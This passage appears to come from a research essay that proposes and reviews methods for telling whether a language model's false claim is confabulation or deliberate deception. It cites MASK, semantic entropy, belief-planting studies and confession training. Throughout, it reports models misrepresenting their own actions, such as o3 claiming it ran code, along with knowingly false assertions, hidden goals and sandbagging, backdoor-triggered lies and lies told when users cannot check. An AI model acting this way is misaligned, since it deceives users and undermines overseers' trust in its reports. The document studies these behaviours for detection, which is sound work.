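2. **Neutral elicitation.** The context contains some pressure that, given the model's training, should push it towards denying the statement. After the smallest change that removes the pressure, the model affirms the statement with high probability, and no other incentive is at work.
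3. **Training-instilled belief.** The model does well on training material that it could only do well on by absorbing the statement.

The first ground covers the compute credits. The second is for cases where nothing in the transcript reveals the answer, and it needs new experiments. The third covers well-known facts, such as the capital of France, and beliefs that researchers deliberately put into a model.

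Each of these grounds can fail. A model may overlook text in its context, particularly in a long one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 measures how often the model misrepresents files, tool outputs or earlier user messages, and reports that Mythos 5.1 invented such inputs significantly less often than earlier models. Any such misstatement contradicts the context, but some could be misreadings. To check for this, we propose giving a fresh copy of the model the same context, stopping just before the claim, and asking neutrally what the file or tool result contains. If it answers correctly ten times out of ten, the original claim was probably not a misreading.

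The third ground can fail because training does not always instil what the trainers intended. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied eight model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known belief, goal or habit. Each had a hidden goal and denied it when asked. One had learned to underperform at mathematics. Tests of its internal state barely distinguished its denials of this goal from its honest denials of goals it did not have, but they did much better once the context included an example of the model underperforming. The researchers concluded that the model did not necessarily believe it had the goal when the context contained no such example.

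### Whether a model can believe anything

Some people object to this exercise because they think language models have no beliefs. They say that a model computes probabilities for the next token, and that calling the result a belief mistakes a text generator for a mind.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges the dispute and defines belief by consistency. A model believes a statement if it affirms it when nothing pushes it to lie, and if its answers to related questions are consistent with it. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will name Paris when asked for the capital, and will give directions to Paris when someone in the south of France asks how to drive to the capital.

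This definition does not assume that the model is conscious, cares about the truth or stores the fact in one identifiable place. It does not even assume that the model has a belief about the question. If the model's answers vary or contradict each other, Ren and colleagues record "no belief". The objection therefore does little to undermine the definition, which could turn out to apply to no model.

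The definition assumes that an answer given in a neutral context shows what the model had available in the original one. This can be false. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their eighth model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With customers on the free tier, it behaved like the original model. It denied the goal to both groups, but its internal state looked like that of a model stating a falsehood when it spoke to business customers and not when it spoke to free-tier customers. The researchers suggest that the model's "free-tier" character might be said to believe its denial. An investigator should therefore attribute beliefs to a model in a particular context, and keep the neutral context as close to the original as possible.

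### Ask again without the pressure

MASK, a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in March 2025, turns the second ground into a standard procedure. It has 1,500 examples, 500 of them private. Each centers on a checkable statement, such as the claim that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

For each example, a person wrote a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false, and the model answers it once. In separate conversations, the model answers a plain question about the same statement three times. For yes-or-no statements, it also answers two related questions. Another language model then records which answer the first model commits to in each response, and a program compares the results. On 150 examples that people labelled by hand, the automatic verdict agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time.

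A response counts as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model consistently gives when asked neutrally, even if the response is true. By this definition, a model that is sincerely wrong about the poverty rate lies if it gives the right figure under pressure.

The repetition is meant to exclude guesses. A model that answered yes-or-no questions at random would give the same answer three times in a row in a quarter of cases, and would also give fitting answers to both related questions in only about 6% of cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues were stricter and used a multiple-choice question only if the model chose the same letter in all ten runs. A model choosing at random among four letters would do that about four times in a million.

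In the 2025 MASK results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least among the ten models whose rates Ren and colleagues list, on 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 lied most, on 63%. Newer models do much better, and the top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard, *MASK*, is about 96%. However, this score is the share of responses that are not lies, so it includes evasive answers and cases with no consistent belief, which together make up roughly 25–35% of responses across models. Having inconsistent beliefs therefore improves a model's score.

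Progress has also been uneven. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that it reached 95.4%. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored lower than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when a system prompt steered it towards such claims. In its hidden reasoning it recognised that the claims were false, and it went along partly because it considered the request "low-harm".

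If a model writes in its reasoning that a claim is false and then asserts the claim, it has knowingly stated a falsehood. It is less clear whether it has deceived anyone, since the system prompt had steered it towards the claim and it may have treated the task as fiction. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid obviously fictional prompts, but they did not check each response for intent to mislead. SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, changed the grading for this reason, so a response no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. By that standard, the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a dishonesty rate of 1.90%, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5. These rates can't be compared with Grok 2's 63% because the grading changed.

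An investigator who copies the procedure has to make sure that the pressure carries no information. Ren and colleagues left out prompts that claim new evidence, since these might change what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues separated pressure from information less cleanly. After recording the model's neutral answer, they gave it a hint that looked like part of an answer key and pointed to a different letter. A student who saw an answer key might sincerely switch. But they also asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key. They knew from its neutral answer that it would not have, so a false "yes" is better evidence of a knowing falsehood than the switch itself.

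Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, object to treating the neutral answer as honest, because a model could have an objective of its own that makes it lie even in response to ordinary questions. This is a real gap in MASK, but it affects only results where the neutral answer is false. In those cases, comparing the two answers can't show whether the model held the truth. A true neutral answer followed by a false one under pressure still shows that it did.

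Showing the model its own answer can help. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question and its own finished answer in a fresh context, without the instruction that had produced the answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Reported belief in deceptive answers stayed low, and across the study low reported belief was a good sign of deception. As a test for deception, it scored up to 0.99 for falsehoods the researchers had requested and up to 0.89 for those they had not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

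Asking a fresh copy of the model works for claims about the world, but not for "I tested the number in code", because the copy can't know what happened in another conversation. For o3, the version proposed here keeps the original conversation up to just before the first false claim. The investigator then asks the model which tools it has and whether it has run any code, and does this about ten times. Consistently correct answers would show that the truth was available to the model when it made the claim, but not that the model was using it.

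### Ask the same question many times

A single answer can look equally confident whether the model has a fact stored or is making it up, but repeating the question can reveal the difference. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, 2023) explains why, using a game of Twenty Questions in which the model has supposedly thought of an object. When the player gives up, the model names one. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one.

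They apply the same reasoning to false statements. A model that is making something up tends to make up different things on different runs. A model that learned something false, or something that has since become outdated, tends to repeat it. A model instructed to sell cars for more than they are worth behaves like a deliberate liar, and this can be detected because it values the cars differently in other contexts.

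Wu and colleagues illustrate these patterns with the first commercial microprocessor, which Intel developed. They imagine repeatedly asking a model who made it, both plainly and as a user who professes loyalty to Intel's rival AMD. A guessing model gives scattered answers to both versions. A model with a false belief answers AMD every time. A deceptive model answers Intel whenever the question is plain and AMD whenever the user is an AMD fan.

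Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, puts a number on the scatter. The investigator samples many answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose 20 samples fall into groups of 10, 5, 3 and 2. The shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, which contribute 0.347, 0.347, 0.285 and 0.230. The total is 1.21 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). If all 20 answers had meant the same thing, the entropy would be 0, and if no two had agreed, it would be about 3.0. An even split among slightly more than three answers would give the same entropy as this example.

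Scattered answers suggest a gap in the model's knowledge, because a model that had stored a definite fact would usually repeat it. They also count against lying, because a model with no settled answer has no truth to conceal. Resampling could also help explain differences between models. Anthropic found that on factual questions without web access, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Resampling could show how many of the extra wrong answers were guesses.

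However, the investigator should resample o3's claim that it ran code, rather than the excuse that protects this claim. If 20 new versions of the excuse variously blamed a closed interpreter, a lost log and a crashed laptop, this would show that the model had no fixed story. But a liar who had not prepared an excuse would also improvise, so the variation would not distinguish confabulation from deception.

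The content of the groups matters as well as their number. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested models developed in China with politically sensitive questions and found that the same model could answer the same question truthfully on one run and falsely on another. The entropy of such answers is well above zero, but the model doesn't lack the knowledge, since it repeatedly gives the true answer. A group of true answers among the false ones is a reason to suspect that the model has the fact and sometimes answers falsely anyway.

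Low entropy is harder to interpret. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" only for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from run to run, and they exclude lies and errors that a model has learned from bad data. A false answer that never changes could be a lie or a learned error. Twenty identical answers also don't rule out a rarer one, because a model that answers differently 14% of the time will still give 20 identical answers in about one test out of 20.

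### Errors the model is certain of

Confabulating models can be confident, so a confident falsehood does not necessarily point to a lie. In the study by Sánchez, many wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80 or more. Internal measures of certainty do not reliably separate confabulation from lying either. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Adi Simhi and colleagues chose questions that a model could answer correctly and then made small changes to the prompt. Some of these changes led the model to give a wrong answer with high certainty, although it had the right one.

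This is a problem for the second ground. MASK counts it as a lie when a model gives a true answer to a neutral prompt and a firm false answer to another prompt, but the changes Simhi and colleagues made to their prompts gave the model no evident reason to lie. The control proposed here is to run a second version of the prompt, with an irrelevant change of about the same length in place of the pressure. If both versions produce the false answer equally often, pressure does not explain it.

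Wu and colleagues studied a different kind of error that models make despite knowing the truth. They gave 16 models lists of invented people who could contact each other, and asked whether a message could get from one person to another along a long chain. In the same conversation, they asked an easier question about part of the chain. They treated a right answer to the easy question as the model's belief, and counted a wrong answer to the hard one as deceptive behaviour. This behaviour became more frequent as the chains got longer.

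But long chains are harder. A model that gets each link right 95% of the time will get all ten links of a chain right only 60% of the time, even if it hides nothing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and add a second score, which measures whether errors lean in one direction on questions of equal difficulty, since random guesses would not. They take high values on both scores as strong evidence of deception. That conclusion seems premature, because a model might use a shortcut on long problems, such as assuming that a chain with no obvious break is complete. Its errors would then lean towards "yes" although it could still answer the easy questions, and it would not need to represent its wrong answers as false.

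Training can also produce falsehoods that a model reports believing. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a morning timestamp. The models answered correctly without the trigger, so they had the facts. Yet when the trigger was present, some reported high belief in their false answers. An investigator who saw only those answers and belief reports would conclude that the models were sincerely mistaken.

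### Force a choice between two answers

Sometimes a model instead claims not to know something it may well know. Clinicians face the same problem with people who feign memory loss. In 1975 the psychologist Loren Pankratz and colleagues described a forced-choice test for patients who said they could not hear, and clinicians later applied the same idea to memory. In the Test of Memory Malingering, a person looks at 50 drawings and then sees 50 pairs, each with one drawing from the set and one new one. The person has to pick the familiar drawing in every pair, even if it feels like guessing.

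Someone who remembers nothing should get about 25 right. The chance of getting 17 or fewer right by guessing is

P(X ≤ 17) = Σ C(50, k) / 2⁵⁰, for k from 0 to 17, ≈ 0.016

or about 1.6%. A person who scores this low has probably recognised many of the drawings and avoided them. Few people who feign go so far, though, so the test's usual cut-off is 45. Even patients with real memory damage tend to reach that score, because recognising a drawing is easy. The higher cut-off cannot be carried over to models, since nobody has a comparable group of models with known, genuine memory loss. Only the comparison with chance remains.

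That comparison works only if a model that doesn't know the answers scores near 25, and for many facts it won't. Suppose the 50 questions are about popular misconceptions, such as whether people use only 10% of their brains. A model that has absorbed the misconceptions will sincerely choose the wrong answer repeatedly, and may well score below 17 without knowing the right answers. Ren and colleagues note that scores on TruthfulQA, a test that covers such misconceptions, at first fell as models became larger, because larger models repeated the misconceptions more often.

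The version proposed here for models therefore uses only arbitrary facts that could not have been in the training data. The investigator writes 50 pairs of statements, such as "the blue crate went to bay 4" and "the blue crate went to bay 7", and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which statement goes into a file. The model reads the file, receives instructions that give it a reason to appear ignorant of the contents, and then answers 50 two-way questions about them. Because of the coin tosses, the number of correct answers follows the formula above if the answers do not depend on the file, even if the model always picks the first option or tends to choose the number 7.

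A score of 33 or more is as unlikely under guessing as a score of 17 or less, and it also shows that the model has the information. Only the low score suggests that the model used the information to avoid the right answers. A second copy of the model should take the test with no reason to appear ignorant. If it also scores that low, it may be systematically misreading the file. An investigator who repeats the test should use a stricter threshold, because in 20 tests of models that know nothing, the chance of at least one score of 17 or less is about 28%.

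The test is useful in a dispute like the one over Fable 5, where the question is whether the model had taken in a file. It is of little use for o3's original claim, because no file about o3's imaginary laptop ever existed.

### Decide what the results allow

An investigator may need only one or two of these procedures, depending on the claim. The table shows how to interpret each likely result. If we go by the transcripts alone, o3's claim to have tested its number belongs in the last row.

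| Result | Did the model hold the truth? | What could still be wrong | Status of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The context states the truth, and a fresh copy reports it correctly every time | Yes | The model may not have used it when it wrote the claim | Contextual evidence already used on models (Hollinsworth and colleagues); the check with a fresh copy proposed here |
| True answer whenever the question is neutral, false answer under pressure | Yes | The pressure may have carried information, or any change of wording may have the same effect | Already run on models (MASK); control with an irrelevant change proposed here |
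| Neutral answers scatter, and the truth is not among them | Probably not, which suggests confabulation or a guess presented as fact | A liar may improvise details too | Already run on models (Farquhar and colleagues) |
| Neutral answers are a mixture of the truth and one falsehood | Probably | The true answers may be lucky guesses if there are few possible answers | Already run on models (Hollinsworth and colleagues) |
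| The same false answer in every context | Cannot tell | It may be a stored error or a settled lie | Already run on models |
| Right on an easy question, wrong on a harder one that depends on it | Cannot tell | The harder question may exceed the model's ability | Already run on models (Wu and colleagues) |
| 17 or fewer right out of 50 on arbitrary facts from the context | Yes, and it probably avoided them | The model may have misread the file systematically | Run only on people; version for models proposed here |
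| 18 to 32 right out of 50 | Cannot tell | A model may hide its knowledge by imitating chance | Run only on people; version for models proposed here |
| No clear evidence in the context, and no repeated or neutral answers | Cannot tell | More runs may help if the model is still available | Not a test |

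## Step two: correct the model and vary the conditions

The first step leaves some claims unresolved, including o3's claim to have tested a number in code. An investigator can then tell the model that it is wrong and see whether it backs down. The reaction means little by itself, because both confabulation and deception can lead a model to stand firm, and a model that gives in may do so only out of sycophancy. The reaction becomes more useful when the investigator changes the conditions one at a time, because a model that represents its claim as false, unlike a confabulating model, has a reason to respond to some of these changes.

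### Why standing firm proves little

Confabulating patients repeat their claims after being corrected, as Patient 1 did about her children, and so do liars. The comparison between patients and models is limited, though, because Patient 1 had severe amnesia and may have forgotten each correction, whereas a correction stays in a model's context until the software removes it. If a model repeats its claim two turns later, the repetition needs a different explanation.

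Part of that explanation may be that models favour an answer when they can see that they gave it, even when they have nothing to gain. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities. They then told it another model's supposed answer and that model's accuracy, and let it change its own answer. In half of the conditions Gemma could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers had replaced it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see it and 32.5% of the time when it could not. When the advice contradicted its answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%.

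In a simpler task, when the researchers replaced Gemma's correct answer with a wrong one, it changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they left its own answer in place. Gemma evidently reconsidered the question instead of just copying the answer it was shown, but seeing its own answer made it overconfident. o3 could have defended its claim for the same reason, without any intent to mislead.

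### How one error leads to the next

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* how an early mistake can lead a model to make more. They asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. It wrongly answered no, giving 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. When they asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly answered no.

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about primes, US senators and flight connections. More than 95% of the responses began with "yes" or "no", so the models had committed to an answer before working it out, and the justification that followed had to fit that answer. In fresh conversations, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false justifications as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

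Nothing in the original questions gave the models a reason to lie. A simpler explanation for these wrong answers is that the models were continuing a text that already contained a "no". An investigator who had only the results of step one might still take the answers for lies, since the models answered a neutral question correctly but gave a wrong answer in the original conversation.

Those models are now outdated, and asking them to reason before answering removed many of the errors, but snowballing still occurs. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how much more likely a false claim becomes when the claim before it was also false. The ratio rose from 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model tested (0.6 billion parameters) to 1.71 in one with 8 billion. The larger models made fewer false claims overall, but their errors clustered more.

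Chakrabarti also found that the model's uncertainty about its next token jumped at the first false claim, then halved within one token. Semantic entropy, the measure of scatter used in step one, was 28–34% lower for false claims that followed another false claim. An investigator who resamples only the later claims could therefore mistake an invention built on an earlier one for a settled belief.

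### Testing how deep a belief goes

Research on planting false beliefs in models offers a stricter test than a single challenge. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, 24 false facts, one of which was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the real figure is 350°F). They then measured what they call belief depth, which has three parts:

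1. **Generality.** The model uses the claim in tasks that depend on it only indirectly, such as writing software for a smart oven.
2. **Robustness.** The model keeps the claim when told to scrutinise it, and through a four-turn debate with another model that points out contradictions.
3. **Internal representation.** The model's activations for the claim resemble its activations for true statements.

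The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the claim. When they put it in the system prompt, the model used it in later tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. When they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, it usually maintained the claim under challenge, often defending it with details from the documents. Only blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, remained easy to undermine. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

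The model in this study defended falsehoods it had learned but gave up those it had only been given, so persistence was more a sign of sincerity than of lying. This could mislead an investigator who expects an honest model to back down and a dishonest one to persist.

### Strong defence with little internal change

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, adapted these tests for models that play historical figures. A model speaking as Darwin may say that an invisible aether carries light waves, a common belief in his day. The researchers wanted to know whether such a model also comes to represent this claim as true.

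The researchers compared three ways of training Llama 3.3 70B. Persona fine-tuning used 300 questions answered in a character's voice. Character training, which was more thorough, began with a written description of the character's voice and worldview, taught the model to prefer answers that fit that description, and added introspective passages written as the character. The third method used bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples. That model did not play a historical figure, so the researchers tested it on other falsehoods, including denials of historical atrocities.

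The researchers began each challenge with a prefill, a false claim inserted into the model's own turn as if the model had written it. They followed it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." and used another model to judge whether the reply maintained the claim. In a separate test, the model answered a question whose answer depended on the claim. Finally, the researchers used a probe, a small classifier that reads truth from the model's activations, to measure how far training had moved the falsehoods on a scale from 0 (the average for false statements) to 1 (the average for true ones).

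| Training | Defend rate | Reasoned from the claim | Shift towards "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 14.2% | 34.5% | +0.05 |
| Character training | 62.3% | 70.1% | +0.12 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | +0.28 |

The persona-tuned model adopted its character almost perfectly, yet gave up the character's false beliefs after a very mild challenge, often while staying in role. The character-trained model defended its claims slightly more often than the misaligned one, although its internal representation of them had moved less than half as far. A model can therefore defend a claim strongly even when its internal representation of that claim has changed little.

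The last two rows are not fully comparable. The 56% covers 390 statements in 13 categories, while the +0.28 covers only those about historical evil. The +0.12 also comes from an earlier layer than the one at which Sturgeon and colleagues measured the misaligned model. For that later layer, they report +0.20 instead of +0.12. However, the smaller Qwen 3 8B showed a similar pattern. Its defend rate was 42% after character training, with a shift of 0.09, and 43% after emergent misalignment, with a shift of 0.15.

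Defence is still related to the probe score. The persona-tuned model defended about 7% of its claims that scored one standard deviation below the average, and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above it. This relationship is much too weak to classify individual claims.

A prompt can also change a model's rating of how well it could defend a falsehood. Asad and colleagues prompted Qwen3-32B to give false answers that sounded honest, then added an instruction to express maximum certainty. Its rating of how well it could defend the answers rose from 0.44 to 0.85, while its rating of how likely they were to be true stayed near zero (0.07 and 0.05). The researchers did not test these self-ratings by challenging the model.

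With a prefill, the investigator writes the false claim, so the test measures how the model treats a falsehood in its own turn, not why it would produce one. To study cases like o3's claim about running code, an investigator should challenge claims the model produced without a prefill.

### When a model gives in to please

Models often agree with users at the expense of the truth, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic model may drop a claim it would otherwise maintain, so dropping it does not show that the model was uncertain. In the latitude study, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as the advice warranted, even though Gemma also tended to keep answers that were visible to it.

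The remedy is to challenge true claims as well, because without this control an investigator might read too much into how often a model defends falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the persona-tuned models defended only 64.9% of claims that were true and accepted in the character's time, and gave up the rest when asked whether they were sure. The misaligned Llama model defended 35% of true statements and 56% of falsehoods, so general stubbornness does not explain its defence of falsehoods.

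An elaborate apology is no better as evidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) collected 603 explanations from six models that had misjudged the age of a text's author. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only four. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, and 68 of its 114 explanations mentioned stereotypes, usually its own. But it also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six. This is a further reason not to rely on Fable 5's admission.

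A model's failure to admit an error is also hard to interpret. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles and rewarded it only for solving them. The 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. When a model did not admit an error, the researchers could not tell whether it had missed the error or had noticed it without saying so. Inserting a paragraph break where an admission would normally begin also made admissions more frequent.

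### Change the evidence, then the stakes

The proposed protocol starts from a transcript that ends with a false claim by the model. The investigator makes several copies, adds a different next message to each and keeps everything else the same, including the layout. The investigator also adds these messages to transcripts in which the claim is true, to see how the model reacts when it has no falsehood to conceal.

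The first condition to vary is the strength of the evidence against the claim. "Are you sure?" contains no evidence. A stronger message gives a checkable argument, and the strongest quotes a record, such as a log with no tool calls. A model that sincerely holds the claim should give it up more often as the evidence improves. A sycophantic model will give in to "Are you sure?" even when its claim is true. A deceptive model should give up only the parts of the claim that the evidence disproves.

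That last pattern describes o3, which accepted that its number was not prime but kept its story about the test. This does not prove deception. A confabulating model could do the same, because the number's divisibility by 3 has no bearing on whether a program ran. Telling the two apart requires evidence about the fabricated claim itself, in this case that a program ran.

The next condition to vary is what the model gains from being believed. In one copy the user will accept only a tested number, and in the other the user says that an untested one is fine. A model that deceives to gain something should do so less often when an untested number is acceptable, while a confabulating model has no comparable reason to change.

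Wu and colleagues tried a related manipulation with their questions about whether a message can pass along a chain of people. Their intention score compares accuracy on connected and broken chains of the same length:

ρ = ln [P("yes" for a connected chain) / P("no" for a broken chain)]

For example, a model that correctly answers 90% of questions about connected chains and 60% of those about broken ones scores ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41, which indicates a tendency to invent connections. The researchers also reverse the wording of the questions so that a general preference for the word "yes" cancels out. Their behaviour score, δ, is how often the model gets the long question wrong but the shorter one right.

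With ordinary prompts, strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro began to contradict themselves in this way at chains of 20 people, and the weaker phi-4 at five. Across the 16 models, the size of the intention score (ρ) and the behaviour score (δ) had a rank correlation above 0.69. The researchers then told GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B that the user had a "strong intuition" that a path existed. This shifted ρ towards invented connections but barely changed δ.

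These results don't rule out that the hint made the models contradict what they believed, although it appeared only to make them more agreeable. The shorter question came later in the same conversation, with the user's hunch and the model's first answer still in the context, so a model keeping up a false "yes" would have got both questions wrong and left δ unchanged. Asking the shorter question in a fresh conversation would avoid this problem.

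Changing the stakes in the prompt may make no difference when a model's incentive to give false answers comes from training rather than from the user. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3 models, which give the mixture of true and false answers to politically sensitive questions mentioned in step one. These models could classify their own responses as true or false almost as well as an uncensored model could. A model whose answers stay the same when the stakes change may therefore still be able to recognize that its claim is false.

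### Change who can check

A liar has more reason to lie when nobody can find out. Casademunt and colleagues mention an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that fabricated a report of search results, and they say it knew the user could not verify them. This suggests deception, but there is only one transcript and nothing to compare it with. The model might have invented the same results for a user who could check them.

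In the version proposed here, only one of two users can see the log of tool calls. If the model is deceiving, it should defend the claim less often to the user who can check. If it is confabulating, the log should make little difference, because the model expects the log to support the claim and might invite the user to look. A model that presented a guess as fact may mention its doubts when the user can see the log.

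Both messages have to refer to the log. If only one did, it might prompt a confabulating model to consider whether it ran anything and correct itself.

### Make admission free

Models may also hide errors because admitting them is penalized. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) described a way to remove that penalty during training. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered, a system message asked it for a separate report, called a confession. The model had to list the instructions it should have followed, judge whether it had followed each one, and note any uncertainties. A grader rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affected the reward for the original answer. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this method to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in and still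 keep the reward for its original answer.

In one example, the model had to write a letter from a chef in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote in its hidden reasoning that exact counts were hard and that it would have to approximate. It then presented a guess as fact by writing "(12)" after a first sentence of 11 words. In its confession, it wrote that it had not met the requirement.

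Averaged over OpenAI's tests, the probability that the model misbehaved and then failed to confess was 4.4%. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, gives separate figures for five hallucination tests. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, so it confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. It also confessed to a nonexistent hallucination in 11% of cases and correctly confessed to none in 42.2%, so about a fifth of its answers without hallucinations came with a false confession.

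A model cannot confess an error it does not represent. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. If a model trained to confess does not report a fabricated claim, the omission is some evidence of confabulation.

The reverse inference is less safe. The model can reread its answer when it writes its confession, and may notice an error that it did not represent while writing the answer. It may also leave out its motive. In a test where the prompt warned that a score above 50% would prevent deployment, Barak and colleagues found borderline cases in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but not to doing so to stay under the limit. OpenAI's tests aimed to provoke misbehaviour in the main answer, and may have put little pressure on the model to lie in the confession.

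Few investigators can retrain the model they are studying, but they can change what the prompt says about the consequences of an admission. One version would say that an admission counts as a failed task, and the other that it carries no penalty. A deceptive model should make more admissions when there is no penalty, while a confabulating model should make about the same number under both prompts, apart from false confessions written to please. Those confessions should show up in the transcripts where the model's claims were true.

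### See whether the model acts on its claim

Clinicians are more confident that a patient believes a confabulation when the patient acts on it. A similar test might work for an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) that falsely says it saved a file. The investigator gives it a follow-up task that needs the file. A confabulating agent should try to open the file, get an error and report that it is missing, whereas a deceiving agent has reason to avoid the attempt, perhaps by writing the file from scratch without saying so.

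The study with the cake temperatures shows why this step can go wrong. The model with the false fact in its system prompt wrote software based on it, but didn't hold it very deeply and often abandoned it when challenged.

The investigator can give a wrong choice consequences by allowing the agent only three more tool calls for a job that takes one call if the file exists and three if the agent has to rebuild it. The prompt should give no sign that anyone is watching. An agent that represents the file as missing should start rebuilding at once, since a failed attempt to open it would leave the agent one call short. An agent that represents the file as existing should open it. When the file does exist, the agent should open it in almost every run. If it fails to do so in many runs, it is probably just cautious.

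| What changes | Confabulation predicts | A guess presented as fact predicts | Deception predicts | Status of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the counter-evidence | The claim goes once evidence contradicts it directly | The claim goes early, often with an admission of doubt | The model concedes only what the evidence exposes | Single challenge and debate already run on models; graded version proposed here |
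| Gain from being believed | Little change | More doubt expressed when an unsupported answer is acceptable | Fewer false claims when there is nothing to gain | Already run on models for reasoning puzzles (Wu and colleagues); version for claims about actions proposed here |
| Whether the listener can check | Little change | More doubt expressed to a user who can check | Weaker defence to a user who can check | Proposed here |
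| Cost of admission | Little change | The model admits that it had no support | More admissions when they are free | Confession training already run on models (OpenAI); varying the cost in the prompt proposed here |
| Chance to act on the claim | The agent looks for the file | The agent makes a cheap check first, if it can | The agent avoids looking or rebuilds the file | Reasoning from the claim already run on models (Slocum and colleagues, Sturgeon and colleagues); acting at a cost run only on people, version for models proposed here |

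### A worked comparison

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a model like o3 is less likely to defend its claims to have run code if the user can check them. The model has no code tool. The investigator collects 200 transcripts, each on a different problem, in which the model says it ran a test. Using 200 replies to one problem would be easier, but the result might apply only to that problem.

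A coin toss decides whether the next user message in each transcript begins "I can see the log of your tool calls" or "I can't see the log of your tool calls." Both versions then ask, "Did you run the test?" Someone who does not know which version the model received marks whether the reply repeats the claim.

The sample size depends on the smallest difference worth finding. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

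n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

so 100 per group is enough. A fall from 60% to 50% would need about 384 per group.

Now imagine that the model defends its claim in 62 of the 100 transcripts where the user cannot see the log, and in 41 of the 100 where the user can. The overall rate is 51.5%, and the test statistic is

z = (0.62 − 0.41) / √(0.515 × 0.485 × 2/100) ≈ 2.97

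If the log made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about three times in a thousand. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 7 to 35 percentage points. The result would also remain significant after correcting for the five comparisons in the table, which lowers the threshold from 5% to 1%.

The investigator then repeats the experiment with a version of the model that has a code tool and did run the tests. Suppose it maintains 95 of 100 true claims when the message doesn't mention the log and 93 when it does. Mentioning the log then lowers the rate by 2 percentage points for true claims and 21 for false ones. The difference of 19 points has a standard error of about 7.7, so the message probably doesn't just make the model retract claims whether or not they are true.

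This would be good evidence that the model's defence depends on whether the user can catch the error, which confabulation does not predict. It would be consistent with deception, but also with a guess presented as fact, because a model that doubts its claim might also back down when someone can check it. To tell the two apart, the investigator still needs evidence that the model represented the claim as false.

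A result showing little change would be less informative. If the defend rates were 58% and 55%, the confidence interval would run from a rise of 11 points to a fall of 17, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

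## Step three: test whether the model can trace its claim to a source

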